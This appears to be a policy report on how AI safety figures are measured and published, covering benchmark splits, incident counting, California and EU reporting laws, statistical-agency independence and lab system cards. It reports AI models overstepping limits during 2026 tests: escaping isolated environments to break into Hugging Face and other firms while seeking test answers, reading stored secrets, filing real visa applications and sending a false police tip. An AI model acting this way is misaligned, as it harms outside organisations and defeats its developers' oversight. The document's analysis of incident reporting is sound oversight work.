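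If the evaluator chooses at random which 100 questions to publish, they should be about as hard as the 300 that stay hidden. A later model that does clearly better on the published questions has probably trained on them, or on something very like them. With this split, a gap of about 11 points would be distinguishable from chance, compared with 18 for METR's current split. The comparison would also avoid the RE-Bench problem, because no type of task would be entirely public.

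The schedule requires the evaluator to write 200 new questions a year. That is easy for short harmful requests but very expensive for METR's longest tasks, which skilled people would have to spend days completing. Old questions also become practice material, like past exam papers, so scores on new questions of the same type may rise without the model getting better at anything else. Evaluators should never publish some questions, such as detailed ones about biological weapons.

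A two-year delay also doesn't help someone who must decide this month whether a model is safe to release. In the meantime, a person outside the developer needs to see the hidden questions in confidence and publish an opinion on whether they measure what they are supposed to.

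## Can AI incidents be counted like crimes or accidents?

Counting AI incidents avoids the question of whether a test resembled real life, because the incidents have already happened. But the count includes only incidents that someone notices, decides qualify and reports. Police-recorded crime rose when officers got better at deciding what qualified as a crime and reporting it, and AI incident counts can change for the same reasons.

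### Counting workplace injuries

Many US employers have to log their own workers' injuries, although they would generally prefer to have few. AI developers are in much the same position with AI incidents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys a sample of employers and publishes yearly figures on non-fatal injuries and illnesses. The injury count depends on five rules, and an AI incident count would need its own version of each.

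| Rule | Workplace injuries | Question for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A work-related injury or illness that leads to time off, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or treatment beyond first aid | Does a break-in that injures nobody count? |
| Reporting | Many employers keep a log (firms with ten or fewer workers and some low-risk industries are normally exempt), and employers in the sample must send in their figures | Who must report, and to whom? |
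| Duplicates | One case per injured worker, so a fire that injures three people makes three cases | If a model attacks three firms, is that one incident or three? |
| Severity | Cases with days off work, cases with restricted duties, other cases | How does stolen data compare with a physical injury? |
| Denominator | Hours worked | Users, requests or agent runs? |

The BLS then calculates

injury rate = cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

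The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A warehouse with six cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3 per 100 full-time workers. If it doubles its workforce and has nine cases the next year, the number of cases rises by half but the rate falls to 2.25.

Employers leave out many injuries. Some don't understand the rules, some pay bonuses for injury-free months, and some workers don't report injuries because they fear for their jobs. Researchers measure the gap by matching the survey's cases to other records, such as workers' compensation claims. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues did this for Michigan in a 2006 paper and found that the national system missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses there. When they also estimated the cases missing from every source, the figure rose to as much as 68%. Michigan may not be typical. The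 undercount would matter less if it were stable, since the trend would still be right, but checking that requires repeating the comparison.

### Counts that start from the news

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near harms involving an AI system. Its editors group reports about the same event, so ten articles about one event count as one incident.

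The OECD's incidents monitor uses software to scan news articles and group those that seem to describe the same event. It separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, a form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. If several databases adopted it, someone could match their entries and remove the duplicates before counting incidents.

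Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, a proposal for a US reporting hub, point out that both systems mainly collect incidents from the media, which are "likely a small fraction of the total". The number they record is roughly

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share that reach the database

Stanford's AI Index reported 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. If AI use grew by 50% in that time (an invented figure) and the share of incidents reaching the database stayed the same, incidents per use would have risen by only 4%. If AI use doubled, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. More interest in AI from journalists would also raise the total, even if AI systems behaved no differently.

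### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the models were looking for the solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first reported.

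The disclosure led other developers to check their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Its models were doing a basic hacking exercise, and a misunderstanding with the testing partner Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers found these cases quickly once they looked, so known incidents rose that summer partly because developers had started searching for them.

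*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and a Gemini model that hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to practise on a copy of a US government form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website. Another of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

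The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. Anthropic's original three incidents involved six test runs, four of which hit the same organisation. The visa applications could be counted as one incident or 20. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited outside platforms. That may be right, but nobody can check it without knowing how incidents were counted. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that the EU's draft guidance assumes one agent and one occurrence per incident. That assumption fits poorly when several agents work together, as OpenAI's did.

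"Escape" is also a poor label for some of the cases. OpenAI's models broke through their containment, but Anthropic's had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took unauthorised actions. That case would be included in a count of unauthorised actions but not in a count of escapes.

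The denominator is just as hard to choose. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, and counting six runs instead gives about 4. Both rates probably make the models look too safe, because a run without an internet connection can't harm an outside company. If only 1,000 of the runs had a live connection (another invented figure), the models would have broken into a real system in 0.6% of the runs where they could.

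### Which definitions covered them?

In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law that also requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In shortened form, an incident is critical if it fits one of four descriptions:

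1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

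Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it requires the developer to be deceived, so hacking another company isn't enough. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) both report that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in has clearly met it. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but they use essentially the same definition, so cases like these still won't have to be reported.

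The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covered it. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

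*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises voluntary guidance with a much wider definition, which three US agencies published in October. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not they affect an outsider. Cases where an agent acts mainly on an attacker's instructions don't count. The guidance also defines near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

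OpenAI has proposed a narrower change that would make California's law cover models in training or testing, and conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

| | California's law | EU AI Act | US voluntary guidance | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
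| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to the state | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | Very likely | Yes |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Not clearly | Disputed | Arguable, since testers left the connection open | Very likely |
| Visa applications | No | Hard to fit | Probably | No |

Except for the state's decision on Hugging Face, these entries are interpretations of the definitions, not official rulings. OpenAI's wording would cover the cases that most embarrassed the industry, but not the visa forms or the false police tip, where a model caused trouble without getting past anyone's security.

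GovAI recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents in training, testing and internal use. That would give statisticians far more cases, but near misses need a separate series because a rise in reports may only mean that staff have become more willing to report them.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Statisticians can compare two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals are in a second catch.

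Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both, so there are 88 known incidents. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 60, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, its 40 entries are a fifth of the total, and the total is 200. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. Here, 112 incidents are on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 shared cases. A standard version that corrects for small samples gives about 191, with a 95% interval of roughly 117 to 265.

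The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same kind of event over the same period, and that whoever compares them finds every match. If they miss four of the 12 matches, perhaps because the two lists describe the victim differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Let θ be the factor by which it raises the odds. Of the known incidents, 48 are only on the first list and 28 only on the second, so

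incidents on neither list = θ × 48 × 28 / 12 = 112θ

The total is 200 if θ = 1 and 424 if θ = 3. The two lists can't show which value of θ is right, because calculating it requires the unknown number of incidents on neither list.

This is why the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor make a poor pair. Imagine that 1,000 incidents happen, newspapers cover 200 of them, and two databases draw only on newspapers. If the databases pick up 60 and 40 of those 200 independently, they will share about 12, and the formula will again give 200. That is a good estimate of how many incidents reached the news, but it misses the other 800. (θ is about 8 in this example.)

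A better pair of lists would be incidents that developers find in their own logs and incidents that victims find in theirs. Both lists would have to record who noticed each incident first, because if a developer warns a victim, the same case will appear on both.

Anthropic has done something a little like a recapture. By September it knew of four break-ins by its models, not counting the UK case. It then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Anthropic reported that the scan found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are few, and a scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Both searches also relied on Anthropic's own transcripts, so they could have missed the same kinds of incident.

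### California's first annual summary

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law exempts individual incident reports from public records requests, so most people may learn about the incidents only through the yearly report.

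The statute requires no particular breakdown, severity scale or denominator. The total will also be hard to interpret because each summary covers incidents the office has reviewed since the last summary, so an incident is counted in the year of its review even if it happened earlier. Delays can be long. A model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic noticed only in late September. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the total could also depend partly on how many staff it has.

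The office can also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, even one that doesn't require them to report to California. If the office allows this, the state's count could fall because developers are reporting incidents to the federal government instead.

The more immediate problem is the definition of a critical incident. If none of the break-ins qualifies, the first summary could show no critical incidents for 2026, and a reader could easily take that as good news. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked in September for advice on widening the definition to include loss of control, and the recommendations published in November propose expanding incident reporting. The order covers what companies must report but not how the office should tabulate it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats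 how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. If the Legislature widens the definition, the office should count incidents under both definitions for at least one year, or the total will jump for reasons unrelated to AI.

Several additions would make the summary much more useful:

| Addition | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Reports received, reviewed and accepted, separately for developers and the public | Whether a low total means few reports or a strict definition |
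| Accepted incidents under each of the four descriptions, with near misses listed separately | Whether the serious cases are growing |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and the report | Whether incidents are becoming more common or developers are finding them sooner |
| Testing, internal use or public use | Where controls fail |
| Who noticed first | How much developers miss |
| Number of developers covered, including those that reported nothing | Whether silence is normal |

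The office's reporting form must already ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require developers to supply usage figures, so collecting denominators would need a new rule or voluntary cooperation. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) suggest that governments request the number of users, the total volume of model use and the degree of tool use. For break-ins, the most useful denominator would be the number of agent runs with internet access. Developers may object that exact usage figures are commercially sensitive, and with so few companies, a detailed table could identify one of them. But broad ranges would be enough to show whether incidents are growing faster than use.

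Even with a good denominator, incident counts will probably be too small at first to show a trend. Suppose incidents rose from three one year to six the next while use stayed the same. Chance alone would put six or more of those nine incidents in the second year about a quarter of the time. For the first few years, readers would probably learn more from a short anonymised account of each incident than from the rate.

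## Who should publish the figures, and who should check them?

From 2027 a public office in California will publish counts of critical AI incidents, but developers publish most other safety metrics about their own products. Official statistics involve a similar conflict of interest, because governments pay for the figures on inflation and unemployment and also want them to look good. Many countries therefore have rules that keep ministers away from the figures.

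### Keeping ministers away from the numbers

A statistical agency is independent when its statisticians, rather than ministers, choose the methods and decide what to publish and when. The UK Statistics Authority, created by a 2007 act, answers to Parliament instead of a minister. American agencies are less separate from the government, as 11 of the 13 main ones sit inside cabinet departments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, belongs to the Department of Labor. A 2018 law requires the agencies to produce objective figures and their parent departments to let them do so, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2024). The association concluded that federal statistics were at risk without more investment and stronger governance.

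Fixed release dates stop a government from delaying bad figures, but not from using them before the public sees them. A minister who sees the inflation rate a day ahead can prepare a flattering explanation, and a trader who hears it can make money. UK ministers and officials used to get major figures up to 24 hours early. Currency traders seemed to anticipate some of these figures, which suggested leaks, and the ONS ended early access to its own statistics in July 2017. The US President still receives the jobs report before the public. In January 2026, President Trump posted a chart that included December job figures the evening before the BLS published them. The White House called this inadvertent.

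Statistical agencies also keep political comment out of their releases, so a president who wants to praise a figure has to do so in a separate statement.

The Office for Statistics Regulation judges British official figures but doesn't produce any. It isn't completely separate from the producers, because it and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) both belong to the UK Statistics Authority. It has still been blunt about the ONS. Its *State of the UK Statistical System 2025* (2025) notes that more ONS statistics are losing accreditation and that rebuilding confidence will be a considerable challenge. One major cause is that fewer households answer surveys, which a regulator can't fix.

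The regulator and its parent authority rely mostly on publicity. In 2017 the authority's chair told Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that his use of £350 million a week as the figure for Britain's payments to the EU was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson disputed this, and a few months later said the figure had been an underestimate.

### Argentina, Greece and the United States

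In early 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. Officials had pressed her for the names of the sampled shops, which the law keeps confidential. Official inflation then fell far below most private estimates. The lower figures made the government look better and reduced what it owed on bonds linked to the index.

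Outsiders could detect the distortion because anyone can look up prices. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected them from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, an index of online prices roughly matched official inflation, but in Argentina it rose nearly three times as fast as the official index. The other four countries are important evidence because they show that online prices can track a normal official index.

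Argentina's government fined private firms that published their own inflation estimates, so opposition members of Congress began announcing an average of those estimates instead. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data. The national statistics institute introduced a new price index in June 2016, after a change of government.

Cavallo's method of checking official inflation figures against prices on supermarket websites could be adapted for some AI safety metrics. Anyone can buy access to a released model, send it harmful requests and roughly compare the results with the developer's figure. But outsiders have no such access to unreleased models or a company's server logs, so they would struggle to detect a false figure about either.

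Andreas Georgiou, a statistician and former IMF economist, got into trouble for correcting Greece's deficit figures. For years Greece had reported budget deficits that were much too low, and Eurostat had repeatedly expressed reservations about the figures. Georgiou took over the Greek statistics office in August 2010. That November the office revised the 2009 deficit to 15.4% of GDP, from the 13.6% reported in April, and Eurostat accepted the new figure without reservation.

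Critics accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Eurostat could confirm his figures but couldn't protect him from prosecution. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, and the courts dropped and reopened the case for years. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence on a different charge, sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. The European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for the content and timing of releases, so the court punished Georgiou for doing what the code required.

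US law does little to protect the BLS commissioner from dismissal. The Senate had confirmed Erika McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, for a term of four years "unless sooner removed". President Trump removed her on 1 August 2025, hours after the BLS published a large downward revision to job growth, and offered no evidence that anyone had rigged the figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

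Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the agency, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026, Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist.

Career staff kept publishing in the meantime, and later revisions lowered the estimates of job growth further. If McEntarfer had been pushing the figures down, they should have recovered after she left. There is also no good public evidence that anyone has distorted them since. The damage is harder to measure, because it comes from every future commissioner knowing they can be fired for an honest revision.

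### What the law makes developers publish

California's law covers AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

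Developers must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's law is similar, while under the EU's rules more of the material goes to officials and less to the public.

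| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same | Summary of training data. A voluntary code adds summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Officials only | Summaries of risks from internal use of models | Filings with a new office in the state's financial regulator | Technical documentation on request, and full safety documents under the code |
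| Who can verify | The attorney general, by investigating and suing | The attorney general and the new office | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

None of these laws prescribes a common set of safety metrics. California requires developers to publish more than the EU does, but the EU gives officials more power to check. California doesn't require an independent audit, so journalists, researchers and campaigners will usually be the first to check a developer's documents.

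### OpenAI and its own rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this kind of check in September 2026. California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says focuses on specific regulatory obligations. The framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

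The Midas Project found none of these tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken California's AI safety law at least three times this year. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It gave Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the framework has no category for loss of control, and OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

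The complaint seems strong on the facts, since anyone can check the system cards. The reason for the omission is less clear. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, or it may have considered its existing ratings an adequate substitute. Readers would know if OpenAI had published a blank entry with a reason.

The earlier complaint was less clear-cut. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that the company believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

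Together, the two complaints show a weakness in the law. Developers write the rules they must follow, so a company with precise commitments is easier to catch in a violation than one with vague ones. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to promise less. Statistical codes avoid this problem because the agencies they cover don't each write their own code.

Public bodies with legal powers can find out more than campaigners can. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The lawsuit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

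These are one side's allegations, and the two totals may rest on different definitions of an incident. Still, a subpoena seems to have produced a count about three times the public one, though apparently not the records behind it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the known incidents. According to the complaint, the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Sending a statistician the same form every month would work better than making an investigator fight for each document.

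### Four ways to divide the work

Developers could continue to publish the figures alone. They know their models best, can test them before anyone else has access, and can publish on launch day without revealing confidential information to an outsider. They also have a legal reason to be accurate about catastrophic risk, because California forbids materially false or misleading statements about it.

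However, a developer that publishes its own figures controls every choice behind them, and the executives who approve the system card may be the ones who want to launch the model. The company could give a senior scientist the final say over the figures and publish a list of everyone who saw them early. Both changes would be easy and are probably worth making, but readers would have to trust the company to stick to them.

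A second arrangement, in which developers publish the figures and outside evaluators check them, already exists and has caught problems. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. METR then found that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

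But the developer usually chooses the evaluator and sets the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's newer terms for embedded assessors remove the veto. Even without a veto, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's criticisms suggest that it hasn't been too lenient, but nothing stops a company from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time.

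If a regulator accredited safety figures, developers couldn't choose their examiner. The regulator would apply the same rules to every company and need far fewer staff than an agency that ran all the tests itself. It could also withdraw its quality mark and set conditions for getting it back, as the UK Statistics Authority did with police-recorded crime.

But a regulator needs settled methods to judge against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an OpenAI proposal for governing advanced AI, which includes audits and certified assessors. It points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or loss of control. Under the proposal, a US government centre would develop them later, together with the companies it measures. The institute expects this to take years and notes that a system of certified assessors doesn't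 exist yet either.

That objection is convincing for loss of control, but less so for a harmful-answer rate or an incident count. A regulator could start by checking whether developers had defined, calculated and documented such figures properly. It would have to explain clearly that accreditation applies to the number, not the model. Crime figures can be accredited even when they show a lot of crime, but a company's marketing department would be tempted to claim that accredited safety figures mean its model has been accredited as safe.

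The most ambitious arrangement is a public agency that collects the data and publishes the figures itself. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposes that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Governments would set the objectives and keep the core data, but could pay universities or companies to do some of the work. They would start with small pilots, such as tracking cases of harm from AI nationally.

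Facial recognition offers the best precedent for having a public body test AI systems and publish the results. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems from a range of companies and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Unlike with system cards, companies had no say in which results NIST published, and buyers could compare products on the same test.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments didn't act, they would know less and less compared with companies, lawmakers would be surprised and respond hurriedly, and private interests would fund measurement that suited them. The first prediction looks good after a summer in which state officials found that their new law didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The last looks only half right, because private organisations did fill the gap, but several of the most prominent, including METR and the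 Future of Life Institute, are nonprofits that often criticise the industry.

Whittlestone and Clark didn't want governments to have privileged access to company information, so their proposal had officials testing products that any customer could buy. That made sense in 2021, but it no longer does. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and some of the models involved were unreleased, so an agency limited to commercial products would have had to learn about the break-ins from news reports.

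Building such an agency is also slow. In March 2020 a commission set up by Congress recommended a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect data on hacking and other security incidents. More than two years later the government had not acted, according to *Why the US needs the Bureau of Cyber Statistics right now*, a CyberScoop article by Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet. Federal agencies already held plenty of raw data but published very little of it.

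Richberg suggests that the bureau begin with the number of incidents and their consequences, using data from federal agencies and their contractors, and from reports that companies would have to file anyway. It would ask which defences the victims had in place only later, because that takes more work to report. An AI agency could follow the same order, starting with the incident reports that state laws already require.

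The main objection to a public agency is that governments have interests too. A government may depend on its own AI companies' models for defence, or may want those companies to beat foreign ones. Argentina and the United States show what can happen when leaders dislike a figure. An agency would need at least the protections that statistical offices have, and preferably a head whom the president couldn't dismiss over an unwelcome figure.

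It would also need experts with no ties to the companies, but such experts are scarce. For example, one member of the writing group for *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports, though none of these moves implies bias.

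The choice can differ from figure to figure. Incident counts are the best candidate for publication by a public agency, because developers must already report some incidents by law and companies' own counts are hard to compare. Developers will probably have to produce the figures from tests of unreleased models for some time, with evaluators checking them inside the companies. Accreditation makes most sense for simple figures that every developer publishes, once a few such figures exist.

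### Should checking wait for better evidence?

*Trust but Verify* is mostly about making the current division of work function. It starts from the dilemma that regulating early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. California responds by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. The companies have most of the expertise, and their disclosures can inform better laws later.

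Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification puts "the cart before the horse". An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and in her view companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute. Some important questions aren't covered by any company's claims. She would rather have evaluators investigate like scientists, choosing their own hypotheses, looking for evidence in several ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

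She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, which they rarely do now because companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could join the argument about standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

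The two positions are closer than they sound, since California's law is also meant to generate evidence. They differ over who decides what to assess. Under California's approach, verification starts from what a company has chosen to assess and disclose, so even a perfect audit of the company's framework will miss any danger the framework omits.

Cotra is probably right about loss of control. British history also supports her order of events, because governments published statistics for well over a century before Parliament created a statutory regulator to judge them. But waiting makes less sense for figures that are already well defined. Checking whether OpenAI published its risk tiers, or whether a harmful-answer rate includes all the test runs, requires no new science.

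Anthropic's "factor of 2" lies between these cases. The claim was specific enough to check, but METR had to produce new estimates to do so, so checking it largely meant producing new evidence. The evidence METR published was heavily redacted but still enough for others to draw further conclusions. Cotra (2026), who hadn't taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, compared the published evidence with the wording of Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

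## How do current lab and evaluator disclosures compare?

Most safety documents give outsiders less to work with than METR's assessment of Anthropic did, and what they leave out varies between organisations.

The best-known American developers all publish a long document about their main models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models on 9 November, alongside a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, dates the one for Gemini 4 Argon to 13 October. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* and SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 are also from 2026. (SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI.)

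Evaluators publish in more varied forms. METR keeps a running series of time horizons and published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published a report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December. The UK's AI Security Institute puts some of its findings in developers' system cards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has compared American and Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI runs AI benchmarks and posts the scores.

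### Ten tests

The table below applies ten tests, drawn from statistical practice, to four of these publications. For the developers, it uses Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 (1 September) and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra (3 September). "Partly" means a publication gives the information for only some results, or leaves out something essential.

| Test | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | METR, time horizons | METR, assessment of Anthropic |
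|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can readers rebuild the headline figure from its parts? | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| 2. Are the measure and its denominator clear? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Are there sample sizes and margins of error? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 4. Are the test settings there? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| 5. Is it clear who ran each test? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
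| 6. Is there a version, a date and a change log? | Partly | Yes | Yes | One-off |
| 7. Do earlier values stay available, with new estimates for old models? | Partly | Partly | Yes | One-off |
| 8. Can anyone outside see the individual records? | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| 9. Does the publisher state what it left out? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Did the publisher announce the contents and date in advance? | No | No | No | No |

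On the first test, OpenAI's system card does slightly better than Anthropic's because it gives scores for separate categories of harm, but it doesn't provide the weights needed to combine them. METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons, so anyone can recompute them. By contrast, readers can't recompute the main estimate in METR's assessment of Anthropic, but they learn more about what is missing than they would from either system card.

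The second test is harder than it looks, because a single card can use several denominators. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts at jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, and counts a success only if the model withstands all of them. For indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page), it averages over single queries and reports an improvement from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, a model with a 99.79% rate would withstand 100 in a row about 81% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model with a 96.23% rate. Both measures are sensible, but a reader who compared them directly would conclude that the model was much weaker against jailbreaks.

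OpenAI's change log deserves its "yes" because it had six dated entries within four weeks of publication. In one, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and that it had replaced the values. The entry doesn't give the old values or the size of the correction, so readers can't tell whether it mattered. In another, OpenAI explained that it had removed a chart to reduce confusion. Anthropic also corrected its June card for Fable 5 two days after publication. The listed corrections range from spelling to the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test, which was "high effort", not "max effort".

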